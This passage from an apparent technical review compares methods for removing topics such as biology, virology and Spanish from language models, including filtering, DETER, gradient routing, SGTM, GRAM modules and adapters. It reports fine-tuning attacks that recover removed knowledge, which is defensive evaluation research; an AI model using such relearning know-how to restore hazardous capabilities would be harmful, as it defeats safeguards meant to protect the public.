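After fine-tuning, the model trained with document filtering matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles but got no better at medical questions. It had probably just learned how PubMed articles are written. Its loss on them before fine-tuning was only 0.23 higher than the unfiltered model's, so a little training on the style was enough to close the gap.

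This also explains why two studies report such different results. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could answer questions and found that it resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi counted the fine-tuning tokens a model needed before it could predict articles and found that 100,000 were enough.

Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest sizes well past the matching point, to 8 million and 16 million tokens. DETER still did better than document filtering, since its models kept a higher loss on medical questions, but by the end their loss was no higher than that of the models with token filtering. Hiding the medical words may therefore work about as well in the long run as training against them, at least on this measure, and nobody has yet tried combining the two.

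### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

DETER shows that a model can learn a topic more slowly than one that was never trained on it, although researchers have often treated the retrained model's learning speed as the best an edited model could achieve.

The network with two weights shows how this is possible. The version that had never learned the topic started with both weights at 0.1 and took about 85 steps to learn it. Pushing both weights down to 0.01 changes the output only from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the network then takes about 130 steps to learn the topic. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in the DETER models, and Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause to future work.

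A high loss before fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. At 1.03 billion parameters, the loss on PubMed articles exceeded the unfiltered model's by 0.21 with filtering alone, 4.05 with RMU and 8.04 with DETER. The excess with RMU was about half that with DETER, but the RMU model needed only a fourteenth as much text to recover.

By the formal definition of unlearning, DETER does not match retraining. It raises the loss on medical articles by 8 over the unfiltered model's, while retraining raises it by 0.21, and that difference is easy to detect. The mismatch counts even though it is in the safer direction. For example, a hospital that had to delete its patients' records from a model would gain nothing from making the model unusually bad at medicine.

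If the aim is to remove a capability, however, the retrained model is useful as a benchmark to beat. A developer who publishes a model's weights wants virology to be as hard as possible to put back, and has no reason to stop at the level of a model that was never trained on it. The retrained model still shows how much biology a model can keep without the virology texts, and an edit that keeps less has done avoidable damage.

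Training a model to imitate ignorance may even hinder that aim. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six other goals for the extra training steps. One was to copy the predictions of a 61-million-parameter model trained on the filtered text, which is close to training the new model to behave as if it had never seen medical text. Gradient ascent gave more resistance for the same loss on general text, although they made most of these comparisons only at the smallest size and with one fine-tuning run each.

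A model could also be slow to learn medicine because it has become slow to learn anything new. Its good performance on general text doesn't rule this out, since that text resembles what it was trained on. Glarou and Jaggi report fine-tuning only on PubMed. Fine-tuning the same models on an unrelated subject new to all of them, such as the rules of an invented game, would show whether the difficulty is specific to medicine.

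## Confining a topic to parameters that can be deleted

Filters miss some text on the topic, and editing a trained model leaves weights that make the topic easy to relearn. Developers can partly avoid both problems by choosing before training which parameters may learn about the topic. They then train the model on all the text and delete those parameters at the end.

### Gradient routing

A training program computes the loss in a forward pass through the network, then computes the gradient in a backward pass. For each parameter, it works back from the loss and multiplies the slopes of the steps in between. If a neuron affects the loss along several paths, the program adds their contributions.

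Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes only the backward pass. It multiplies some of the slopes by an extra number α, which depends on how someone has labelled the text. If g(v) is the resulting slope of the loss with respect to the output of neuron v, then

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over the later neurons u that use v's output. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks learning along that path, and a negative α reverses it, as in gradient ascent.

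Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, each with a single weight that is also its output. The network predicts A + B, the correct prediction on topic text is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both weights start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training raises both to 0.1 in the first step and eventually to 0.5. Deleting B would then remove only half of what the network has learned.

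If α is set to 0 on the path from A to the sum whenever the text is about the topic, A still contributes to the prediction, but training on that text no longer changes A. A stays at 0, while B rises to 0.1 in the first step and eventually to 1. Deleting B then returns the prediction to 0.

Programmers can do this with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. They replace a neuron's output a with

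α·a + (1 − α)·stop(a).

The value is still a, whatever α is, but its slope is now α.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For the stories about trees, Cloud and colleagues built a method called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) on this idea:

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to each of the first five layers of the 28-million-parameter network.
2. Route: train from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of tree stories, weaken or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those five layers.
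3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then repair some of the damage by training briefly on 64 retained stories, usually for no more than two steps.

The routing works word by word. In a story marked as being about trees, Cloud and colleagues set α for each word by comparing how often it occurs in the forget set and in the retain set. The word frequencies and mixing weights that they list imply these values for the original neurons:

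| Word in a tree story | α |
|---|---|
| tree | −0.75 |
| bird | 0.27 |
| flew | 0.67 |
| animals | 0.74 |
| mom | 0.99 |
| room | 1.00 |

The original neurons therefore learn normally from most words in these stories, but they learn in reverse from "tree", at three quarters of the normal strength. The added neurons learn normally from every word.

Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with retraining on filtered stories, and varied the share of tree stories that were labelled. Both methods treated unlabelled tree stories as stories to retain. When every tree story was labelled, the retrained model was the hardest to teach about trees again with 64 tree stories. ERA did about as well on this test as the post-hoc method RMU, after the researchers corrected for the general damage ERA had done.

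When some labels were missing, ERA did better than retraining, both before and after the 64 stories. Both models had trained on the unlabelled tree stories, but deleting the added neurons removed much of what the ERA model had learned from them.

The drawback was a higher retain loss, which increased as Cloud and colleagues routed more text. Samples from models trained on 1.6 million stories show the damage. Given the opening about a big oak tree, the retrained model wrote about Bob and his thread in mostly good English, while the ERA model produced "The tall Chir, a tiny birds and a perfect to they all flew". Even in a story about Lily, which should have been unaffected, the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

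The missing noun was presumably "tree". With the remaining neurons, the model apparently still wrote up to a point where "tree" would fit, but was unlikely to produce the word. A model that had never read about trees would have written that the toy was hidden under something else.

Cloud and colleagues worried that this suppression might explain the whole result. With a negative α, the original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely while the added neurons learn to make it more likely, which they call an "internal tug of war". Deleting the added neurons would then leave only the suppression. But in a preliminary check, the ERA model's loss was lower than the retrained model's on the routed words and higher on the other words in tree stories. Suppression alone should have produced the opposite pattern. General damage could still explain part of the higher loss on other words, given how garbled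 the samples are.

A control model had extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons hardly changed its loss, so the effect of deletion in ERA must come from the routing.

### Selective gradient masking

A later version of gradient routing, selective gradient masking (SGTM), works on whole texts instead of words and applies to every layer. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove Spanish and biology.

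Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons that processes the result. Before training, the method reserves 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for the topic. This is about 3% of the neurons in the Spanish model, which has 2,048 per layer, and about 1.6% in the biology model, which has 4,096. The reserved parameters include each reserved neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

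They then divide the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as on the topic | Whole network | Set the gradients of all other parameters to zero | Reserved only |
| Marked as retained | Set the reserved parameters to zero | Normal | All others |
| Unmarked | Whole network | Normal | All |

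On topic text, the reserved parameters can use what the rest of the network has learned about ordinary language, so they only have to learn what is specific to the topic. On text marked as retained, the network learns to work without the reserved parameters. This is meant to limit the damage when Shilov and colleagues permanently set those parameters to zero at the end of training.

Only text that a classifier is confident about needs to be in either marked group. For biology, a random tenth of the other articles was marked as retained and the rest were left unmarked, so any biology in the unmarked articles trained the whole network.

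SGTM blocks gradients at a different point from the earlier method. Suppose neuron A in the two-neuron network also has an outgoing weight, by which the network multiplies A's output before adding it to the sum. The slope for this weight depends on A's output and the error, so the program can calculate it without going back through A. A stop-gradient on A's output therefore doesn't prevent training on the topic from changing the outgoing weight.

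A stop-gradient also keeps the gradient from passing through A to earlier layers. Those layers receive a gradient calculated as if changing A's output had no effect on the loss, so even the parameters meant to learn the topic get distorted updates. SGTM first computes the complete gradient and then discards the part for parameters outside the reserved group, so the reserved parameters in earlier layers get the same gradient as in ordinary training.

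Shilov and colleagues tested both approaches on Wikipedia. With stop-gradients, the final model's losses on biology and on other subjects were roughly those that a model retrained without biology articles had reached 20% of the way through its training. They also tried activation masking, which switches off the unreserved neurons and heads entirely when the model reads biology. It was less wasteful than stop-gradients but gave no better trade-off than filtering out the biology articles. The stop-gradient test wasn't an exact rerun of ERA, because it used an α of 0, whereas ERA used negative values for some words.

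### Results for Spanish and biology

In the Spanish experiment, filtering was hard to beat when every Spanish story was labeled. But when Shilov and colleagues left any unlabeled, SGTM gave a higher Spanish loss than filtering did. At every error rate they tried, SGTM also gave a higher Spanish loss and a lower English loss than the stop-gradient method.

With 1% of the Spanish unmarked, SGTM's final Spanish loss was almost the same as that of a model retrained with a perfect filter. Its English loss was about what the model trained with the imperfect filter had reached 80% of the way through training. This comparison understates the extra training SGTM required, because its run was about twice as long. SGTM trained on every story in both languages, while the filtered run used only the English stories and the few Spanish ones that the filter missed.

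A classifier can also flag English text by mistake. Filtering discards this useful text, while SGTM uses it to train only the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues varied how often the classifier missed Spanish and how often it wrongly flagged English. Filtering gave lower English loss than SGTM over most of the range, but the gap narrowed as the labels got worse. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did, especially when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it.

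In the biology experiment, the finished models had these compute ratios:

| Test articles | SGTM | Retrained without biology | Retrained also without medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General topics | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter while keeping much more of the neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues think the SGTM model learned less biology from the medical and chemical articles than the weakly filtered model did, while still learning other things from them. They found the same pattern when they removed "Military and Warfare" instead, with history, biography and transportation as the neighbouring subjects.

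On general topics, SGTM performed as well as the original model would have with 5% less training. Shilov and colleagues give this figure in their results but put it at 6% in their introduction and at the end of the analysis, presumably because they rounded differently. In one place they describe it as the overhead of the masking operations, but they calculated it from the final loss, so it measures how much less the model learned, not extra processing time. The shortfall is larger against the retrained models, which used the same number of steps. On the same measure, SGTM's performance on general topics corresponds to about 14% less training than the weakly filtered model's and 17% less than the strictly filtered one's.

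The SGTM model's compute ratio on biology was 0.01 after the deletion, but deletion accounts for only a small part of the difference from the original model. The ratio was already only 0.15 before the deletion, so the method had largely kept the model from learning biology in the first place. The articles marked as biology had trained just one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, which probably couldn't learn nearly as much as the whole network could.

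Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which training on biology text could also change the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) and the neurons' outgoing weights. This raised the ratio on biology before deletion to 0.70, but the ratio after deletion was still 0.12, more than twice that of the weakly filtered model. A developer who wants to use both the complete model and the reduced one therefore has to accept less thorough removal.

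### How much unmarked text teaches the remaining parameters

To put a number on what escapes the reserved parameters, Shilov and colleagues define leakage. They train ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, which shows what Spanish loss to expect from each amount. They then look up the amount that would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model after deletion, and calculate

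leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unmarked Spanish tokens in the SGTM run).

One run left a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unmarked. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. To let through only 965,000 tokens, a filter would have to catch 99.87% of the Spanish. SGTM achieved the same Spanish loss with only 80% of the Spanish labeled. In the 64-million-parameter models, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled, and it was higher in smaller models.

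The true leakage may be somewhat higher than 0.7%. Shilov and colleagues didn't apply the logit-bias calibration from their other Spanish results to this calculation, so a few very unlikely words may have raised the loss, and a higher loss corresponds to fewer tokens. The true leakage could also be lower. In this experiment, the marked Spanish stories also trained the embeddings, and they didn't delete the embeddings, so some of the remaining Spanish may have come from there and not from the unmarked stories.

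### Absorption

It isn't obvious why leakage should be so low, since unmarked text trains the whole network. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption:

1. Marked text builds features (internal units that respond to something in the text) in the reserved part of the network.
2. These features are also active on unmarked text about the topic, where they improve the predictions.
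3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The two-neuron network illustrates the last two steps. Suppose training alternates between marked topic text, from which only B learns, and unmarked topic text, from which both neurons learn. The first marked text raises B to 0.1. The error on the next, unmarked text is then 0.9 instead of 1, so A rises by only 0.09. If this continues, A ends at about 0.32 and B at 0.68. If a filter had removed the marked text and the network had no B, A would have learned from the unmarked text alone and ended at 1.

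If B reaches 1 before any unmarked text appears, A learns nothing. Real training mixes marked and unmarked text throughout, but the reserved parameters may still learn useful features for the topic first. Training on unmarked text might then strengthen those features more than it builds new ones in other parameters.

This explanation requires the reserved part to be active when the model processes unmarked text. Cloud and colleagues have some evidence for this from DEMix, a method that replaces each block of neurons with two, one for tree stories and one for everything else. Only one of the two is active at a time, and unlabelled tree stories use the one for everything else. When any labels were missing, deleting the tree block from a DEMix model made it better at predicting tree stories. The remaining block had trained on the unlabelled tree stories and all the retained text, while the tree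 block had trained only on the labelled tree stories. We would expect this improvement if the absorption explanation is correct, though DEMix also differs from ERA in other ways.

Routing a few words also seems to capture related ones. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on web pages and routed only the token "California", so that its gradients could reach just one entry in the list of numbers passed between layers. After training, the output vectors most aligned with that entry included those for "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Schwarzenegger". This is weak evidence for absorption, because language models usually learn similar output vectors for related words even without routing.

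Another experiment routed 20 words about viruses and cells to reserved neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology. After a short repair on web text and some relearning on two biology documents, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on web text was only 0.03 higher. The biology increase remained 0.17 with the 20 routed words left out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. The experiment included no retrained model of this size for comparison.

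ERA's success with missing labels could also have another cause. On labelled tree stories, the original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely, which may cancel some of what they learn from unlabelled ones. That would keep the forget loss high even without absorption. This can't happen in SGTM, which blocks updates but never reverses them.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect Spanish labels, turned off all masking, and computed the gradient for individual test stories. To compare parameter groups of different sizes, they divided the magnitude of each group's gradient by the magnitude of its weights.

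Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others, and English stories did the reverse. The reserved parameters also got much larger gradients from Spanish stories than from English ones. An unlabeled Spanish story would therefore mostly change the parameters that Shilov and colleagues intended to delete, as absorption predicts.

However, the other parameters got only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. The leakage results show that unmarked Spanish still taught these parameters very little Spanish, so the size of an update does not by itself determine how much a network learns. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, and leave this to future work. For example, the updates from different Spanish stories might largely cancel out, or they might adjust the other parameters to work with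 the reserved ones and so be of little use after the deletion.

The measurement also comes from a finished model trained with all its Spanish labelled. It shows where an unlabelled Spanish story would affect the network after it has specialised, but not how the network came to specialise or what happens early in training when some labels are missing. Recording gradients throughout a training run with some unlabelled Spanish could test whether their direction predicts the final leakage.

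Roland and colleagues also found that routing removed more than filtering when half the labels were missing. The compute ratios on the removed subjects were 0.60 for routing and 0.85 for filtering. They list absorption among the possible explanations, none of which they have investigated directly yet.

### Whether the model is just worse at everything

An SGTM model has a higher loss on general topics than the retrained models, but this general damage alone can't explain its high biology loss. Shilov and colleagues found that at any given loss on general topics, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. The same was true when they matched the loss on medicine, chemistry and environment instead.

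It could still explain some of the resistance to relearning. In the biology relearning test, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, compared with 325 for the weakly filtered model and 50 for the RMU model.

To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with the weakly filtered model after 8,500 of its 9,689 training steps and the strictly filtered model after 8,000. Both had slightly higher losses on general topics than the finished SGTM model, so neither could benefit from a better general starting point.

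SGTM now needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model to reach the original's biology loss, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model for roughly the first 100 steps. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering in the main test therefore probably came from its weaker general performance. The sevenfold difference from RMU is much too large to explain this way, since SGTM's general performance fell short of the original's by the equivalent of only about 5% less training.

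The undertrained models aren't perfect controls. Shilov and colleagues took them from a run before its learning rate had finished falling, so these models may have encoded more knowledge than a model from a completed run with the same loss.

The relearning curves also suggest that SGTM removes some knowledge less deeply than filtering does. At the start of fine-tuning, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster than that of the undertrained, weakly filtered model, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially, so it came back quickly, while the rest took as long to learn as it did for a model never trained on the biology articles.

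## Separate modules for several topics in one model

A model with one group of reserved parameters comes in two versions, with the topic and without it. That is enough for a developer who wants to remove biology for everyone, but not for one whose customers need different topics. For example, a vaccine laboratory needs virology, a company that tests computer networks for weaknesses needs cybersecurity, and schools need neither. If each topic had its own removable group of parameters, one model could serve them all, and the developer could decide after training which topics each customer gets.

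### One expert per domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tried this before gradient routing existed. It trained language models on text from eight sources, including medical papers, US court opinions, web pages and Reddit comments. It replaced the single block of neurons in each layer with eight of equal size, called experts, one for each source. When the model trained on a court opinion, only the legal expert in each layer was active. The attention heads and embeddings learned from all eight sources. At test time the model can blend the experts, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far.

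Gururangan and colleagues switched off one expert at a time in a model with 512 million parameters, and compared the result with a model retrained from scratch without that source. The figures are perplexities:

| Text | All experts | Its expert switched off | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
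| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On medical papers, switching off the expert raised the loss by 0.41, while retraining raised it by 0.57. Some of the difference probably comes from medical knowledge in the shared attention heads and embeddings, which is why Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert doesn't guarantee forgetting. On web pages, switching off the expert raised the loss more than retraining did. The retrained model had an eighth expert trained on old books in place of the missing source, which may have helped it on web pages.

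The design needs a lot of text on every topic, because each expert has to learn ordinary English for itself. The smallest of the eight sources had 700 million words. When Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on SimpleStories, with four story categories as removable topics, each topic's expert learned from only about 2% of the stories. The compute ratio was 0.18 on the topics the model was supposed to keep and 0.25 on all other stories. Given a story about a boy preparing fireworks, a topic expert wrote "time was running out, and time was", and kept repeating itself.

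Part of this failure may come from testing one expert at a time, so that the average of 0.25 presumably includes tests in which a topic expert had to predict stories about other topics. Blending the experts, as Gururangan and colleagues do, would probably have helped.

DEMix also needs a label for every document. When Cloud and colleagues left some stories about trees unlabelled, deleting the tree expert didn't remove the topic from the model.

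### A shared core and small modules

Roland and colleagues avoid the need to learn English several times over by adding a core that is always active. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Every layer contains one large block of neurons, which belongs to the core, and a much smaller block for each removable topic. For an input x, the layer computes

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …,

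where each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core also includes the attention heads and embeddings. A module only has to supply what the core lacks, so it can be small. In the SimpleStories model, the core has 1,856 neurons per layer and each module has 192.

During training, the label of a batch determines which parts of the network are active and which of them learn:

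| Batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one random module | All active parts |
| Text on a topic | The core and that topic's module | The module always, the core sometimes |
| Unlabelled text | The core and every module | All parts |

The "sometimes" in the table depends on two settings. The first, p_as (for "auxiliary spread"), is the probability that a batch on a topic also updates the core. At 0, only the module learns from text marked as being on the topic. These are the compute ratios at the two extremes on SimpleStories:

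| p_as | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The core also learns general English from topic stories, so it becomes slightly worse at everything if it never trains on them, but if it always does, it keeps most of the topic after the topic's module is removed. Roland and colleagues chose a setting between these extremes, 0.3, for their main experiment on stories.

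The other setting, p_cr (for "core robustness"), is the probability that a random module is active while the model trains on general text. At p_cr = 0, the modules are not trained on general text and interfere with the model's performance on it. The compute ratio on general stories is 0.98 with all the modules off but only 0.87 with one on. For values of p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio is about 0.93 in both cases. At p_cr = 1, a module is always active during training, so the core comes to depend on having one, and the ratio falls to 0.79 with all the modules off.

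A third setting, p_af, controls how often the training program picks text on a topic. Developers can raise it for a rare topic, but the program then picks general text less often.

With p_as at 0.3, the core learns from about three in ten batches on topics it isn't supposed to know. GRAM therefore can't give the guarantee that retraining gives. Setting p_as to 0 wouldn't restore the guarantee, because a module that has trained on the topic may be active while the core trains on general text and so affect the core's updates. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting model is close enough to a retrained one.

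### Results on children's stories

For SimpleStories, Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model with their five models retrained on filtered data. They also used MaxEnt, the editing method that pushes a model towards uniform guesses, to remove the same topics from the original model. These are the average compute ratios:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
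|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of retraining on every measure, a difference smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Fine-tuning on 128 short excerpts per topic, about 33,000 tokens, brought the MaxEnt model almost back to the original model's level.

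The samples suggest that deleting a module removes its topic but preserves the model's ability to tell stories. Given an opening in which Samuel hears a whirring sound before dawn, the GRAM model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, the model wrote that Samuel saw "tiny robots working in the fields". The model retrained without alien stories also explained the noise with a robot.

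Roland and colleagues then increased the number of topics from 4 to 20 while holding their combined share of the training text at 20%, so each topic's share fell from 5% to 1%. The ratio stayed near 0.88 on general stories and 0.9 on topics kept. On removed topics, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and from 0.71 to 0.84 after, and tended to rise as topics were added. The modules therefore don't interfere with each other much, but 0.84 is close to 0.9, so with many small topics a little fine-tuning may recover much of what the deletion removed. It's hard to say how much of this is due to GRAM, because the experiment has no retrained models for comparison, and a model that never read stories from a category making up 1% of the data would also predict them fairly well.

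### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the larger test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The removable topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each topic had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. Since three of the topics consist mostly of scientific papers, the general text also included papers on other subjects. Otherwise, a model trained without virology might have had a high loss on virology papers just because its training text contained no scientific papers.

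GRAM again nearly matched the retrained models on general text, kept topics and removed topics. MaxEnt also did well initially. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of a removed topic, which undid most of MaxEnt's edit. GRAM and the retrained models resisted relearning about equally well.

This was a limited attack. It used half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the text on the topic in the original training data. Roland and colleagues report only one learning rate for each model size, whereas Lee and colleagues tried ten in their relearning tests. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the topic even from a retrained model.

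The agreement on topics kept also depended partly on oversampling. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM run, the sum for a module could include gradients from general text, which diluted what the module learned about its topic. To compensate, Roland and colleagues sampled the topics three or four times as often as they occur in the data. They later found a way to keep the gradients separate. In a 200-million-parameter model with normal sampling, this raised the ratio on topics kept from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed topics at about 0.7. They now think normal sampling is enough, but the comparison used only one run of each kind.

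### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage over retraining was clearest when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in tests on models with 400 million parameters. GRAM reached a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than the filtered model, with 0.96 against 0.99.

They got good results only after shrinking each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of the original model's neuron blocks. A developer who doesn't know how many labels are missing may not know which size to choose. They also tested only the version with all four topics removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model with such small modules still knows a topic like virology well enough for the customers who are meant to have it.

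### Adapters on a filtered base

A simpler way to make topics removable is to train a base model without any of them and then teach it each topic separately. Fine-tuning a full copy for each topic works, but the developer then has to store and run several models. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) take less space because they leave the base model's weights frozen and train only a small correction to some of its tables of weights. Each corrected table W becomes W + BA, where A and B are much smaller tables.

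In the 800-million-parameter model, one such table has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million. The correction consists of two smaller tables, 1,600 × 128 and 128 × 6,400, which together have about 1 million entries, a tenth as many. Correcting two tables in each of the 24 layers takes 49.2 million parameters per topic, the same number as in one of GRAM's modules.

Removing a topic means leaving out its adapter. The remaining model never trained on text labeled as being on that topic, so if the labels are complete, it is a model retrained without the topic, which GRAM's core is not. This is a strong argument for adapters. At 800 million parameters, they also did about as well as GRAM on general text, kept topics and removed topics.

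On children's stories, adapters had a lower ratio than GRAM on removed topics (0.69 against 0.77), probably because their base model was weaker rather than because they removed the topics more thoroughly. Their ratio on general stories was also lower, at 0.84 against GRAM's 0.94. Roland and colleagues gave every method except filtering the same total amount of training, so training the adapters left less for the base model. Dividing the ratio on removed topics by the ratio on general stories gives about 0.82 for both adapters and GRAM, and about 0.81 for retraining.

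The kind of module added seems to make little difference. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues trained adapters by GRAM's rules, and trained small blocks of neurons by adding them to a base model trained on filtered data and fine-tuning. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module.

Adapters did worse in two situations. When half the labels were missing, the base model trained on the unlabelled virology papers, and leaving out the adapter couldn't remove what the base had learned. The ratio was 0.85, the same as for filtering. Adapters also interfered with each other when several were switched on at once, whereas GRAM predicted virology about equally well with only the virology module on and with all four on.

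Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better than the adapters do. One possibility is that the adapters learn overlapping corrections. Suppose the base model gives a technical phrase a score of 2 where 3 would be right. The virology adapter learns to add 1, and so does the cybersecurity adapter, because the phrase occurs in both kinds of paper. With both switched on, the score is 4. In GRAM, the core also learns from some of these papers, so it may learn the shared correction and leave only the differences to the modules. But GRAM was never trained with several labelled modules on at once, so this explanation is only a guess.

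### What the combinations cost

If a developer can switch n topics on or off independently, there are 2ⁿ versions of the model. Retraining needs a separate run for each version, and when the topics are rare each run costs nearly as much as the original. GRAM needs one run, but the developer has to keep all the modules in memory. With modules as large as those in the 800-million-parameter model, the numbers are:

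| Topics | Possible versions | Retraining runs needed for all of them | Parameters in the modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 197 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 492 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 984 million |

The compute saved in practice depends on how many versions of the model customers want. For the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared, training GRAM takes one-fifth of the compute that filtering does. With 20 topics, the modules would hold more parameters than the original model, but only active modules add to the computation for each token. One active module makes the neuron blocks 10% wider, and four make them 40% wider.

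A developer can test 20 modules one at a time, and perhaps all 190 pairs, but not all of the million or so possible combinations. The evidence that modules combine well comes from versions with one topic or all four, and it covers only how well they predict text. Two modules that are harmless separately might still let a model work out something dangerous when both are on.

### Millions of sources in one pool of neurons

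Separate modules become impractical when someone may want to remove any one of millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let documents share neurons. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator seeded with an article's title selects the 100 neurons from the pool that are active when the model processes that article.

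Each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles, so no article has neurons of its own. But two articles share on average only 1.25 of their 100 neurons, and there are roughly 10²³² possible sets of 100 neurons.

Unlike GRAM, this method never blocks an update. When the model trains on a fact that occurs in only one article, both the always-active neurons and the article's own 100 neurons start to learn it. Training on the next articles partly overwrites the fact in the always-active neurons but leaves most of the article's own 100 unchanged. Those 100 therefore learn the fact sooner, which leaves little error for the other neurons to correct. If a fact occurs in many articles, the always-active neurons learn it too, because the model trains on it repeatedly.

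Ghosal and colleagues remove an article by replacing its selection of neurons with that of the most similar article. They tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions, and counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answers got on average. The model lost the facts that a retrained model also didn't know. It kept the facts that several articles share and those that the retrained model could infer from other articles. Gradient ascent and NPO destroyed facts from similar articles about as fast as those from the article they were meant to remove.

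Another experiment used a model trained on web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books treated as a single source. With the books' neurons off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model retrained without the books, and it relearned them about as fast as the retrained model did. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps. Given the opening sentence about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the books' neurons on and about a city council with them off. The web pages probably mention Harry Potter too, so turning off these neurons removes what the model learned from the books, but not everything it learned about him.

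The method is poorly suited to removing a subject article by article. Anything that many virology articles have in common should end up in the always-active neurons, and that includes most knowledge of virology. A developer who wanted to remove the subject would have to treat all the virology articles as one source from the start, which again means giving the topic its own module.

Turning off a selection also leaves the knowledge in the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the title and the random number generator can turn it on again. Ghosal and colleagues note that setting an article's neurons to zero would remove it permanently, but they tested only switching selections on and off. Each permanent deletion would remove an eightieth of the remaining pool on average, so after 100 deletions about 72% of the pool would be gone, along with much of what the model knew from other articles.

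### Experts trained by different owners

The most complete separation comes from never training the parts together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each owner of private data copies the model's neuron blocks and trains the copy, called an expert, on that data, keeping everything else frozen, including the original blocks and the attention heads. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that the combined model uses to decide which experts should process a token. The owners then hand over the finished experts without sharing their data.

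Deleting an expert removes its data from the model exactly, because no other expert trained on that data. An optional last step can leave a slight trace, since it tunes the lists on public text chosen for its resemblance to the private data. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but stayed about as good at other tasks.

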